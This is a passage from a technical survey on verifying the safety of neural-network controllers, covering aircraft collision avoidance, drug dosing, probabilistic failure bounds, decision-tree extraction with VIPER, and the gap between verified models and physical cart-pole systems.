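Envelopes contain terms such as squared speeds, but most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. A companion algorithm, Mosaic, replaces the nonlinear conditions with linear approximations, runs an ordinary verifier, and checks every apparent violation against the exact conditions. One of the aircraft proofs below would have failed without this last step.

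Teuber and colleagues tested eight networks for vertical collision avoidance, one for each previous advisory, against an intruder in level flight. They proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe. For these, the program took 3.7 to 5.5 hours to list every region with a violation, and found between 5,259 and 49,428 such regions per network. In one case, the pilot has been climbing at 1,500 feet per minute or more, the network advises a descent instead, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later.

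This result doesn't contradict Julian and Kochenderfer's proof for VerticalCAS. Their analysis starts 40 seconds before the encounter with no earlier alert, while the analysis here covers every state in the envelope's invariant, including some that a flight may never reach from that start.

VerSAILLE is useful only where someone has written and proved an envelope, as researchers had already done for collision avoidance. It is also limited by network size, and the largest networks Teuber and colleagues verified had 270 ReLUs.

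Sirman, Conway and colleagues (2026), in *Vancomycert*, divide the work in a similar way but write the long-term proof themselves. Their network chooses doses of the antibiotic vancomycin, which can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The network has to satisfy one condition at each dose:

current concentration + highest concentration the new dose can add ≤ safe limit

The network verifier Marabou checks this for all permitted inputs. A proof by induction, which the proof assistant Rocq checks, then extends the result to any number of doses. The induction relies on doses being far enough apart that the concentration from the previous dose is already falling when the next one begins to act.

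Sirman and colleagues trained this network on simulated dosing decisions rather than by reinforcement learning, which they suggest as a next step. They didn't evaluate how well it treats patients. The proof covers only overdoses, so a network that gave almost no drug would also pass.

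## Bounding the probability of failure

The proofs so far have to hold for every run the model allows, so a single failing run, however unlikely, rules out a proof. A yes-or-no answer is therefore unhelpful when every step is partly random. A motor may occasionally ignore a command or carry it out twice. The policy may also sample its actions at random, for example because it has to act on incomplete observations or balance several objectives.

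Stochastic policies usually give every action some probability. Suppose a cart-pole policy pushes right with a probability of at least 1% in every state. Nine pushes to the right in a row drop a pole that starts upright at rest, so the correct yes-or-no answer for nine or more steps is "unsafe", even though the probability of those pushes may be only 10^−18. A more useful result is an upper bound on the probability of failure within k steps that holds from every starting state.

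### Defining the probability step by step

Write p(s, k) for the probability that a run from state s fails within k steps. Then

p(s, k) = 1 if s is unsafe

p(s, 0) = 0 if s is safe

p(s, k) = the sum of P(s, s′) × p(s′, k−1) over all next states s′, if s is safe and k is at least 1

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. Bacci and Parker apply this to policies whose actions sometimes "stick". With probability 0.2, the system executes an action twice within a single time step. If the policy chooses action a in state s, the last line becomes

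p(s, k) = 0.8 × p(f(s, a), k−1) + 0.2 × p(f(f(s, a), a), k−1)

A computer can calculate the probability of failure over k steps exactly for one starting state when k is small. Each step has two possible outcomes, so seven steps lead to at most 128 final states. But 500 steps could lead to 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, and the initial set contains infinitely many starting states. The verifier therefore groups states into regions.

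### A bound from two regions

Let region A contain the states in which the pole is nearly upright, and region B those in which it leans. From A, a single push leaves the system in A and a repeated push takes it to B. From B, a single push takes the system to A. The policy pushes right in one part of B, where a repeated push drops the pole, and left in the rest, where a repeated push leaves the system in B.

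These rules form a Markov decision process, a finite model in which each state offers one or more choices and each choice has its own probabilities for the next state. Here the states of the model are the regions. B offers two choices because the model doesn't record which part of B the system is in. To stay on the safe side, the verifier always takes the choice with the higher probability of failure:

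A(k) = 0.8 × A(k−1) + 0.2 × B(k−1)

B(k) = the larger of 0.8 × A(k−1) + 0.2 and 0.8 × A(k−1) + 0.2 × B(k−1)

Both start at zero when no steps remain. The results are:

| Steps | Bound from A | Bound from B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.072 | 0.232 |
| 7 | 0.193 | 0.332 |
| 500 | over 0.9999999 | over 0.9999999 |

The true probability can be much lower than the bound of 0.193. Suppose every repeated push that leads to B ends in the part where the policy pushes left. Then a pole that starts in A never falls, and the bound is above zero only because the verifier treats B as one region. If the verifier stores the two parts of B separately, the bound from A drops to zero.

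Bacci and Parker prove that the highest failure probability in such a model is at least the true probability for every state in the region. Their model also counts a region as failed if it contains one unsafe state. A low bound therefore guarantees a low probability of failure, but a high bound doesn't show that the policy is dangerous.

### MOSAIC

Bacci and Parker named their method MOSAIC. It is unrelated to Mosaic, the algorithm that Teuber and colleagues use with control envelopes. MOSAIC represents regions as boxes. Starting from the initial boxes, it uses branch and bound to divide each box into parts where the policy chooses only one action, then uses interval arithmetic to enclose the results of a single action and of a repeated one. Each result becomes a new box. The program stops at the chosen horizon, or earlier along any branch that touches an unsafe state. PRISM, a standard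 tool for probabilistic models, computes the bounds.

The output is a map of the initial set with a separate bound for each part. The program splits any part whose bound is above the level the user will accept and recomputes its branches.

Bacci and Parker tested MOSAIC on cart-pole and on a pendulum that has to stay upright. They trained both policies with the sticky actions switched on, so the policies had a chance to learn to cope with them. The longest horizon they report is seven steps:

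| | Cart-pole | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 4 | 2 |
| Regions in the model | up to about 75,000 | up to about 160,000, or 225,000 after 50 rounds of splitting |
| Time | about 30 minutes | about 50 minutes |

In cart-pole, large parts of the initial set had bounds close to zero. In the pendulum, one side of the initial set had a bound of exactly zero, and splitting revealed more areas with no risk within seven steps.

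### Seven steps and 500

At cart-pole's usual time step, seven steps last 0.14 seconds, or 1.4% of a full episode. Some dangers are unlikely to arise in that time. For example, the chance that four actions in a row stick is about 0.5% within seven steps but 47% within 500. A policy that can't survive such a streak could look very good over the shorter horizon.

Running the same program for longer soon becomes impractical. Every part of a region has two successors, one for a single action and one for a repeated action. If the number of regions only doubled with each step, 75,000 at step 7 would become 9.6 million at step 14, unless many coincided.

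Short proofs can be joined to cover a longer episode. Suppose that from every state in a set S, the probability of failing within seven steps or ending outside S is at most q. An episode of 500 steps that starts in S fits into 72 such blocks, so its failure probability is at most 72q. Keeping this below 1% requires q to be below about 0.00014. MOSAIC bounds the chance of failure within a block but not the chance of ending outside S, so its bounds cannot be joined this way.

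### Policies that choose at random

A stochastic policy is harder to verify because its action probabilities can vary between states in the same region. For example, it may push right 62% of the time in one corner of the region and 77% in another. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) handles this with interval Markov decision processes, which give each transition a range of probabilities instead of a single value.

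Such a policy computes a score z for each action and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

probability of action j = e^(z_j) / (the sum of e^(z_i) over all actions i)

This probability rises with the action's own score and falls as any other score rises. Let l_i and u_i be the lowest and highest scores of action i in the region. The probability of action j is then at most

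e^(u_j) / (e^(u_j) + the sum of e^(l_i) over the other actions)

Swapping l and u gives the lower limit. If the score for "right" lies between 1.0 and 1.4 and the score for "left" between 0.2 and 0.5, the policy pushes right with probability between 0.62 and 0.77.

The formula printed in the 2022 paper has 1 − l_i in place of l_i, which looks like a mistake. In this example, the printed formula would lower the upper limit to 0.65, which is too low if some state in the region has scores of 1.4 and 0.2.

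With only two actions, bounding the difference between their scores can again give a tighter result. For instance, if the score for "right" is always 0.7 to 0.9 higher than the other, the probability of choosing it is between 0.67 and 0.71.

To bound the risk, the solver gives the most dangerous successor the largest probability its range allows, as long as the total is still 1. Suppose a push to the right leads to a region with a failure bound of 0.30, and a push to the left leads to one with a bound of 0.05. The worst case is 0.77 × 0.30 + 0.23 × 0.05, or about 0.24. (The paper's printed proof gives every action its upper limit at once, which here would add up to 1.15. The theorem still holds, because the policy's real probabilities lie within the ranges and add up to 1.)

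Wide ranges give poor bounds, so the program splits a region until no action's probability varies by more than a chosen amount. Before it solves any slow optimisation problems, it samples 1,000 states in the region. If the probabilities at those states vary too much, it splits the region straight away, at a place that separates high probabilities from low ones.

### How the shape of the sets changes the bound

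With a limit of three hours per run, the method reached 20 steps for a bouncing ball, seven for cruise control and six for a pendulum. The ball's policy has to hit it often enough to keep it bouncing. The table gives the bounds on the probability of failure, with running times in brackets:

| Task | Reuses earlier sets | Rectangles | Octagons | Sampled template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, large initial set, 20 steps | yes | 0.63 (30 min) | 0 (33 min) | not reported |
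| Ball, large initial set, 20 steps | no | 0.006 (91 min) | 0 (111 min) | not reported |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | yes | 0.084 (85 min) | 0.078 (60 min) | 0.47 (70 min) |
| Cruise control, 7 steps | no | 0.040 (176 min) | 0.031 (152 min) | 0.038 (113 min) |
| Pendulum, 6 steps | yes | 0.057 (71 min) | timed out | timed out |

The octagon result proves that the ball never stops bouncing within 20 steps, so the rectangles' bound of 0.63 is entirely an artefact of the calculation. Most of it comes from a shortcut in which the program can continue from an earlier set instead of storing a new one that lies inside it. This saves time, but the earlier set may be much larger. Some of the rectangles contained most of the other states the ball visits, and their successors eventually overlapped the unsafe set. Without the shortcut, the rectangles' bound falls to 0.006, but the analysis needs three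 times as much computation.

The researchers chose the directions in the sampled template to follow the places where the policy changes its behaviour. With the shortcut, this template did much worse than octagons on cruise control. They attribute this to the template grouping together large areas, which later overlap the unsafe set.

The cruise control horizon is also very short. If a step lasts 0.1 seconds, as in the 2021 proofs for unlimited time, a crash within seven steps is barely possible, because the follower has to start near the smallest permitted gap, three metres, and near the highest permitted speed, and then speed up at nearly every step. Even the best bound, 0.031, is therefore weak evidence of how safely the policy drives.

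### Longer horizons

According to Marzari and colleagues, low-probability failures over long horizons remain an open challenge. One way to reach further is to replace the growing tree of regions with a certificate, as in the proofs for unlimited time. Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, use a function B with these properties:

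B(s) ≥ 0 for every state

B(s) ≥ 1 for every unsafe state

the average of B after one step ≤ B(s) for every safe state s

The probability of ever failing from s is then at most B(s). By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with one cent in a game that never pays out more than it takes in on average has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a dollar.

Many systems have no useful bound of this kind because their risk keeps accumulating. A one-in-a-million chance of failure per step adds up to 0.05% over a 500-step episode and 16% over an hour of cart-pole, and the total approaches 100% as the number of steps grows. For such systems, Zhi and colleagues let the average of B rise by up to c per step. The probability of failure within T steps is then at most B(s) + cT. With B(s) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 6% for 500 steps and 51% for 5,000.

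They tested the method on cart-pole with random errors in the observations. When each error was at most 0.01, they proved that the policy never fails. At 0.03, simulations produced 207 failures, so they could only bound the probability of failure. Computing a certificate for such a bound took 31 to 48 minutes. MOSAIC took about as long to analyze seven steps, but on a different computer and with a different source of randomness.

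The theory requires the policy's action to vary continuously with the state, which rules out standard cart-pole, where the policy chooses between two fixed pushes. The published bounds are also averages over 10,000 starting states, so they could hide a few starting states where failure is likely.

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) considers the probability of reaching a goal without failing first, with no time limit. To prove a success probability of 99.9999%, an ordinary certificate has to rise from at most 1 in the initial states to at least a million in the unsafe ones. Checking such a steep function requires a very fine grid. Taking logarithms reduces the required rise to about 14.

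With this change and tighter limits on how steep the networks can be, they verified 99.9999% on all four of their two-dimensional tasks, in under three minutes on average. On a pendulum, their version of the earlier method verified only 80% and took 12 minutes. In a preliminary test with four state variables, the new method reached 99.99% within 90 minutes for five of ten random seeds.

However, the program adjusts the policy while it searches for a certificate, so the guarantee may not apply to the policy that reinforcement learning originally produced. The guarantee also covers each run only until it reaches the goal. Showing that a pole stays up afterwards would require a separate proof starting from the goal set.

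Recent work continues both approaches. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (2026) lets the certificate change from step to step and derives its conditions from the same kind of recursion as p(s, k). *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) uses finite models to bound the probability of meeting a requirement within 60 steps. If the policy is a neural network, such a model must also include bounds on the policy's actions in every region.

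### Chance in the starting state

All the bounds above concern random events during a run, and each certified bound applies to a particular starting state or to every state in a region. A different kind of claim treats the starting state itself as random. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, draw N starting states and try to prove each one safe for every image that a trained image generator can produce there. With confidence 1 − δ, the probability that a new random start is safe is then at least

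(share of sampled starts proved safe) − √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

If all 10,000 sampled starting states pass, the policy's probability of success is at least 98.6%, with 95% confidence. This probability is averaged over starting states, so a policy that always fails from 1% of them could still satisfy the bound, though it would violate a guarantee of 98.6% success from every starting state.

The horizon matters again when the physics model is learned from data. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses held-out data to set a margin of error around each predicted state, so that the true state falls outside the margin with at most a chosen probability. The simplest way to bound the probability that any margin fails during a run is to add up these probabilities. If each margin fails at most 0.1% of the time, the bound for 500 steps is 50%, and a bound of 1% would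 require margins that fail at most 0.002% of the time. The paper therefore also considers a more efficient bound that covers the whole sequence of predictions at once.

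## What to do when the result is inconclusive

When a verifier returns "unknown", it makes sense to look for a real failure first, because finding one settles the question.

### Checking the suspected failure

The verifier can report the step at which its computed set first touches the unsafe set. Some types of set also let the user trace that contact back to a starting state. A Taylor model, for example, is written in terms of the starting values, so the user can find the values that bring it closest to failure and simulate from them. A chain of boxes doesn't record how later states depend on the starting state, so the user has to sample starting states, keep the ones whose runs come closest to failing, and sample more densely around them.

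If a simulated run enters the unsafe set, the policy is unsafe for the given initial set, and a tighter reachability calculation can't change that. The policy needs retraining, or the user has to accept a smaller initial set. If every run stays well away from the unsafe set, the computed set probably overlaps it only because of overapproximation, though simulation can't prove this. The same runs help with the next stage because they show at which step the computed set starts to grow larger than the true reachable set.

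### Finding the source of the looseness

At that step, the user can test the policy bounds and the physics separately. Samples for both tests should come from the computed set rather than the simulated runs, because the verifier has to cover the whole computed set.

| Source | Sign | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Network bounds | The policy's actions at sampled states span a much narrower range than the computed bounds | Use a tighter network verifier, or split the set before bounding the policy |
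| Dynamics | With the action held fixed, the computed next set is still much larger than the sampled next states | Use smaller sets, higher-degree polynomials or, in continuous time, shorter integration steps |
| Set shape | Both tests look tight, but the set contains combinations of values that no simulated run produces | Use zonotopes or a better template, or merge fewer sets |
| Switching | The set lies across a boundary between two actions at many steps | Split the initial set so that each part crosses the boundary as a whole |

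In *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (2022), Tian, Zhi and colleagues give an example where most of the error comes from the network. They applied Polar, a tool that approximates both the network and the physics by polynomials, to a system with two variables. At the third step, the error term was ±0.98 for the network and at most ±0.17 for the physics. One step later, these had grown to ±4.47 and ±0.46. The network's share may be even larger, because the physics calculation starts from the loose range of actions computed for the network.

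In the earlier two-neuron cart-pole example, the set shape made the result inconclusive, because the verifier enclosed two separate groups of states in a single box. A better network verifier would not have helped, since the policy actually takes both actions somewhere in each box.

### Splitting, refining and shortening

Splitting the initial set is the simplest remedy because it needs no change to the verifier. In the two-neuron example, cutting the ranges of angle and angular velocity in half at zero gives four parts. In the part where both are positive, the policy pushes right at the first step and left at the second from every starting state. In the part where both are negative, it pushes left and then right. The other two parts contain the line where the policy switches between left and right, so they need further cuts.

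Halving the range of each of the four cart-pole variables produces 16 parts, and halving them again produces 256, so it is better to split only the parts that are still unknown. The result may be partial, for example "safe" for 250 parts and "unknown" for six. A partial result is more useful than a single "unknown", and it shows where to concentrate the simulations.

Analysts can also refine the grid in only part of the search domain, as with the mountain-car cells that could reach themselves. A finer grid everywhere would have put most of its cells where the coarse grid was already good enough.

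If none of this works within the available time, the user can shorten the horizon. The single-box calculation for the two-neuron policy stays clear of the unsafe set through step 7, so it proves safety for 0.14 seconds. This result is valid, but it has to be reported as "safe for seven steps, unknown afterwards". A proof for a smaller initial set, such as the one CORA used for cart-pole in the 2026 competition, is also valid, but the report has to state that restriction.

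### Extracting a decision tree with VIPER

A user who controls the training can also change the policy to make it easier to verify. One option is a decision tree, which chooses an action through a series of tests such as "is the pole's angle at most −0.014?". All states that lead to the same leaf of the tree get the same action, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate a network.

Good trees are hard to train directly. VIPER, the algorithm that *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* introduces, trains a network first and then teaches a tree to imitate it:

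1. Run the current policy for several episodes. In the first round this is the network, and afterwards it is the latest tree.
2. Label every state visited with the action the network would choose there, and add these examples to the training data.
3. Draw a new sample from the data, favouring states where a mistake would be costly.
4. Train a tree on the sample with CART, a standard tree-learning algorithm.
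5. Repeat, then keep the tree that performs best in testing.

The tree has to generate its own episodes because its small mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited. If the training data came only from the network's episodes, the tree would have no examples of how to recover.

The weight in the third step is

weight of s = V(s) − the smallest Q(s, a) over all actions a

where V(s) is the total future reward if the network acts from state s onward, and Q(s, a) is the total if the first action is a and the network takes over afterwards. Suppose the wrong push in one state drops the pole and loses 150 points, while in another state it costs one point. The first state is then 150 times as likely to enter the sample. An imitation method that counts all mistakes equally could spend many branches on states where either push would do.

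In the Atari game Pong, with positions and speeds as inputs instead of pixels, VIPER needed a decision tree of 769 nodes for a perfect score. The same method without the weights needed 7,967. Finding how far a state could move before the smaller tree's action changed took under three seconds per state. For the same check on a neural network, Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the five test states and timed out after an hour on the fifth.

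In a simplified Pong, a 31-node decision tree extracted from a neural network scored perfectly in 50 test games, but the verifier found that it could lose. When the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could oscillate and miss it. The original network didn't fail this way. Because the tree was small enough to read, the researchers found the bad decision and corrected it by adding one test at the top. Making the paddle slightly longer also solved the problem. With either change, they proved in under five seconds that the tree never loses. The proof covers unlimited time because it shows that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps.

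### What VIPER's cart-pole proof covers

The cart-pole proof mentioned earlier is much narrower. It limits the pole's lean for ten steps from the usual set of initial states, under a linear approximation of the physics. The solver took 1.5 seconds. The tree's task was to move the cart to the right while keeping the pole up, so the proof does not limit the cart's position. A tree with one test and two leaves was enough for a perfect score over 200 steps, 20 times as many as the proof covers.

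The same study also reports a stability proof, but for a different policy. Neither the reinforcement-learning network nor the tree extracted from it was stable, since a perfect score requires only that the pole stay up. The researchers therefore extracted another tree from a conventional controller, with a linear formula at each leaf that gives a continuous force. They proved that this tree brings the system to rest at the upright position from any state with all four variables within ±0.03, a box that fills about 13% of the usual initial set. The proof uses a polynomial approximation of the physics and analyses only the leaf that contains the upright position, so it is complete only if no run crosses into another leaf's region on the way.

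### Verifying trees in continuous time

Using a decision tree as the policy removes the neural network from the calculation, but the general problem remains undecidable. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) proves that no algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time in every case, even with the simplest physics, where the action directly sets how fast each variable changes. This is because a tree can test a number stored in a state variable and add or subtract one, which is enough to simulate a general-purpose computer.

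The problem is PSPACE-complete for a finite horizon and the same simple physics. An algorithm can solve it using memory that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, but all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

One algorithm for verifying decision-tree policies works well on many practical cases. It passes the current set of states down the tree. If a test has the same result for every state in the set, the whole set follows one branch. Otherwise, the algorithm encloses the set in a box, cuts the box at the test's threshold and sends each piece down its own branch. At a leaf, the action is fixed, so a Taylor model can follow the piece through continuous time until the next decision. Most of the error comes from enclosing sets in boxes before these cuts, so a large tree can be easy to verify if the reachable sets rarely lie across a threshold.

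The cart-pole decision tree pushes left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 radians or its angular velocity is at most −0.201 rad/s, and otherwise pushes right. The analysis followed 25 decisions, or half a second, and found that the sets of angle and angular velocity repeat, which proves that the pole stays up forever. Schilling and colleagues give the limit on the angle as 0.06 degrees in one place, but the starting angles already reach 0.05 radians, so the limit must be 0.06 radians, or 3.4 degrees.

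As with the 2021 proofs for unlimited time, the result doesn't cover the edge of the track. The tree doesn't use the cart's position or velocity, so it can't bring a drifting cart back. The printed equations also differ from Gymnasium's, giving an upright pole an angular acceleration of about 8.1 rad/s² after a push, compared with 14.6 in Gymnasium. If the program uses the printed equations, the proof applies to a pole that accelerates more slowly than Gymnasium's.

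For Gymnasium's discrete mountain car, a decision tree with four tests gets the car to the top within 132 steps from any starting position between −0.505 and −0.445, which is 30% of the usual starting range. A general-purpose tool failed on the cart-pole tree as soon as it had to split a set, at the fifth of the 25 decisions. The new algorithm also failed in a preliminary attempt to verify a cart-pole that starts with the pole hanging down.

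### Training with one action or one linear rule per region

VIPER changes the policy after training, whereas Tian and colleagues build the regions into the network before training starts. They divide the state space into boxes and add a first layer that replaces each variable with the two ends of its interval. With intervals 0.1 wide, the state (0.35, 0.25) and every other state in its box become (0.3, 0.4, 0.2, 0.3), so the rest of the network receives the same input for all of them and must choose the same action.

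The verifier runs the network once per box to find the action for the whole box, so the network's size and type of neuron no longer matter. At each step, the verifier cuts the current set along the edges of the boxes, looks up the action for each piece, applies the physics, and merges neighbouring results to limit their number.

A constant action is a crude rule, so the policy may need many regions. In 2023, Tian, Zhi and colleagues, in *Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks*, gave each region a linear rule instead:

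action = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

The network receives the region and outputs the coefficients b and c₁ to cₙ. This reduced the number of regions needed to reach the target reward from 254 to 16 for cart-pole and from 412 to 1 for a quadrotor with 12 state variables.

The two studies compared their policies with ordinary networks of the same size, which they checked with Polar and another tool, Verisig 2.0:

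| | One action per region | One linear rule per region |
|---|---|---|
| Proved with the new method | 28 of 28 | 26 of 26 |
| Ordinary networks proved by Polar | 24 of 28 | 20 of 26 |
| Ordinary networks proved by Verisig 2.0 | 11 of the 14 it supports | 9 of the 14 it supports |
| Largest speedup over Verisig 2.0, on one processor | 176 times | 439 times |
| Extra training time | 7 to 81% | 6 to 30% on the four tasks in the main comparison |
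| Reward | similar to ordinary networks | similar to ordinary networks |

The gains were largest for big networks. With one action per region, the verifier was slower than Polar on some small networks, because fine regions produce many pieces to follow. The main evidence on reward is a set of training curves averaged over five runs, which look much the same with and without the regions. The researchers verified only policies that had reached a good reward, so the results don't show how much the restriction would reduce reward on a harder task.

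The two most impressive proofs in the 2023 study are also narrower than they sound. The quadrotor's policy has only one region, so it is a single linear formula for each control input. The verifier analyzed it over 15 steps in about 18 minutes, while Polar completed two steps of the ordinary network in two hours. This shows that a simple controller was enough for the task of climbing above a certain height. For cart-pole, the appendix lists a starting set in which three variables are fixed at 0.02 and the angle varies only from 0.020 to 0.021 radians. If those numbers are correct, the proof covers only a line segment in Gymnasium's four-dimensional initial set, and so none of its volume.

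*Trainify*, by Jin, Tian and colleagues, chooses the size of the regions automatically. It trains a policy on coarse regions, checks the required properties, splits only the regions where a property fails, and resumes training. The repeated checks make training longer, but they reveal problems while the policy can still adapt.

### Training with a reachability bound

Another approach keeps an ordinary network but uses the verifier during training. Methods such as α,β-CROWN compute bounds from the policy's weights using operations that are differentiable almost everywhere, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each weight would move the computed reachable set. The program adds a penalty when this set overlaps the unsafe set, and adjusts the weights to reduce the penalty while still optimizing for reward.

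The type of bound used in training affects what the policy learns, as the motor from earlier shows. Suppose the motor cancels a fraction k of the pole's angular velocity at each step. The real range of velocities is multiplied by 1 − k, but interval arithmetic treats the motor's action as independent of the velocity and multiplies the range by 1 + k. Training against the interval bound would push k toward zero, so the motor would do nothing. A bound that preserves the relation between velocity and action would correctly push k toward one.

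*Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) uses this approach to prove safety for the first K steps. It models the physics with a ReLU network, so the policy and physics together form one network that α,β-CROWN can bound. Training starts with a short horizon and lengthens it in stages. The program stores regions of states that were unsafe or nearly unsafe at earlier stages, because training that improves the policy at step 20 can make it worse at step 5.

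If the proof succeeds for only part of the initial set, the program can keep the policy for that part and train another for the rest. The finished controller then selects a policy based on the starting state.

Wu and colleagues tested the method on lane following, vehicle obstacle avoidance, and three drone tasks, one with moving obstacles. The verified horizons were up to about ten times as long as those of five existing methods, and the policies earned high reward. The policies also stayed safe in simulations well beyond the verified horizon, but those simulations are only test evidence. The proofs apply to the network that represents the physics, so any difference between that network and the real system has to be handled separately.

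In two 2026 results mentioned earlier, training on whole sets of states and certified training both produced models that were faster to verify.

### Proving the original policy instead

All these methods verify a different policy from the one originally trained. This does no harm if the new policy is the one that will run, though it has to pass its own tests and may earn less reward. For example, VIPER's tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 points, about 4% less than the network it imitated. But a developer can't run the network and cite the tree's proof, because either can have a fault that the other lacks. The simplified Pong tree, for instance, had a fault that the network didn't.

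A success rate of 28 out of 28 on specially trained policies is weak evidence that the user can prove a policy someone else has already trained. For that policy, the user still depends on better bounds, splitting or a shorter horizon.

An exact conversion avoids the objection. *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree* (Chang, Dahlin et al., 2023) describes how to turn a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state. Each test in the tree checks whether a particular neuron is on or off, which, given the results of the earlier tests, depends only on a weighted sum of the inputs. After the neuron tests, further tests compare the scores of the actions. The conversion uses linear programming to remove branches that no input can reach. The network can then run the system while the verifier works on the tree.

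The conversion took less than a minute for every network tested, and it made verification up to 21 times as fast for mountain car and twice as fast for cart-pole. The study's plots of step-by-step times for cart-pole are for small networks, with one or two hidden layers of eight neurons. The tree's size grows polynomially with the network's width, but the exponent rises with the number of inputs and layers.

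Even with the trees, a single formula covering the whole cart-pole run could not be solved within 60,000 seconds for horizons beyond ten steps. Chang and colleagues reached 25 steps by computing a new box after each step. Their cart-pole claim also covers only the pole's angle at the end of the horizon, so proving it would not rule out the pole leaning too far earlier and then recovering.

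## What a proof says about the physical system

A reachability proof is about a set of equations and network weights, and it applies to a machine only as far as they match what the machine does. *Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) reports tests of verified policies on a real cart-pole. A policy trained by deep reinforcement learning that made 100 decisions per second was severely unstable. Policies trained by an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to the weights and follows those that raise the score, balanced the pole reliably at both 50 and 100 decisions per second.

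### Assumptions that can fail

| Assumption | How it can fail on a real cart | How to check or relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Equations of motion | The track has friction, or the motor delivers less than 10 newtons | Compare predicted with measured motion, and add a disturbance that covers the difference |
| Time step | Decisions come late or at irregular intervals | Log the timing, and repeat the proof with a delay or a range of step lengths |
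| Disturbance bounds | Someone knocks the cart harder than in any recorded run | Record runs under more conditions, and monitor the errors during use |
| Exact observations | Sensors are noisy or badly calibrated | Calibrate them, and add a bounded error to the policy's input |
| Initial set | Someone releases the pole at 4 degrees instead of within 2.9 | Measure the state and refuse to start outside the set, or prove a larger set |
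| Search domain | The cart or pole moves faster than the assumed limit | Prove that the loop has no exits, or switch to a backup controller at the edge |
| Arithmetic | The deployed network uses rounded weights | Verify the deployed weights, and allow both actions near a tie |

A disturbance can account for a wrong constant in the equations. If the real pole is 5% longer than the modelled one, its angular acceleration is about 5% smaller. That changes its angular velocity by at most about 0.017 rad/s per step, so the verifier can add an error of ±0.017 rad/s at every step. This is sound but pessimistic, because it allows the pole to be too long at one step and too short at the next. The verifier could instead treat the length as a state variable that never changes, which adds a dimension to the calculation.

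Accounting for delays requires changing the model. If each push arrives one step late, the verifier has to store the pending push as part of the state. Delays can make a safe system unsafe, and the VerticalCAS proof no longer held when the pilot responded late.

Observation errors can be large. Many real cart-poles measure only position and angle, and calculate the velocities from successive readings. A sensor that divides a full turn into 2,000 positions has a resolution of 0.0031 radians. Over a 0.02-second step, rounding alone can cause an error of 0.157 rad/s in the angular velocity, more than half the change produced by one push.

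*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (2026) describes an indoor robot with a separate safety module, or shield, that can override the main policy. Verification certified 77.1% of the shield's input domain as safe. The robot had no collisions in 18 real episodes with the shield on, and a collision rate of 27.8% with it off. Even if the true collision rate with the shield on were 15%, 18 episodes would pass without a collision about one time in twenty. The guarantee also requires calibrated sensors. If a distance sensor reads 10 centimetres too far, its readings may stay within the certified domain while the robot hits a wall.

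The user can search for the limit of the initial sets that can be proved safe. *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control* does this by moving the starting condition step by step toward a critical one, where the calculation can no longer establish safety.

Developers often compress a network before deployment, for example by storing its weights as 8-bit integers. This produces a different policy, so the verifier should check the compressed weights. It could instead bound the difference between the two networks' outputs and treat that difference as an error in the action. But for a policy that chooses between only two pushes, a tiny difference in outputs can reverse the push near the switching line.

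### Choosing a disturbance bound from measurements

The simplest way to choose a bound is to record the cart's state s, the push a and the next state s′ at every step, then compute each error s′ − f(s, a). The largest error in each variable gives a bound that covers all the recorded runs, though a new run may exceed it.

Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, calculate how likely that is. The user supplies a model and says where errors may enter, for example in the force, the motion or the sensor reading. A linear program then finds error ranges that account for every recorded run while keeping the predicted sets small. If it has to choose d range widths from n independent runs, the average probability that the model covers a new run is at least

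1 − d/(n + 1)

With one width for each of the four cart-pole variables and 500 runs, the model covers a new run with 99.2% probability, averaged over possible data sets. A second formula accounts for the chance that an unlucky data set gives a worse model. For a pendulum with five widths and 500 runs, the model covers a new run with at least 95% probability, at a confidence above 99.9999%. Raising that probability to 98% takes about 1,160 runs.

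In the formulas, each run counts as one sample because the steps within it are not independent, so 500 runs of ten steps give 500 samples, not 5,000. The guarantee covers only new runs of the same length. The pendulum runs in the experiments lasted half a second, so a similar guarantee for a full cart-pole episode would need ten-second recordings.

The new runs must also come from the same conditions as the recorded ones, so data from a level bench give no guarantee on a sloping one. For hardware changes, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues recommend widening the error ranges immediately, then recalibrating them with new measurements (*Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2026). They tested their approach on a car's brake system.

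The choice of reachability algorithm also affects whether a safety result carries over to the physical system. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), it does if the verifier uses the same algorithm that was used to fit the error ranges, or one that over-approximates more. A tighter algorithm might produce sets that no longer contain all the measurements.

### When a credible bound leaves nothing to prove

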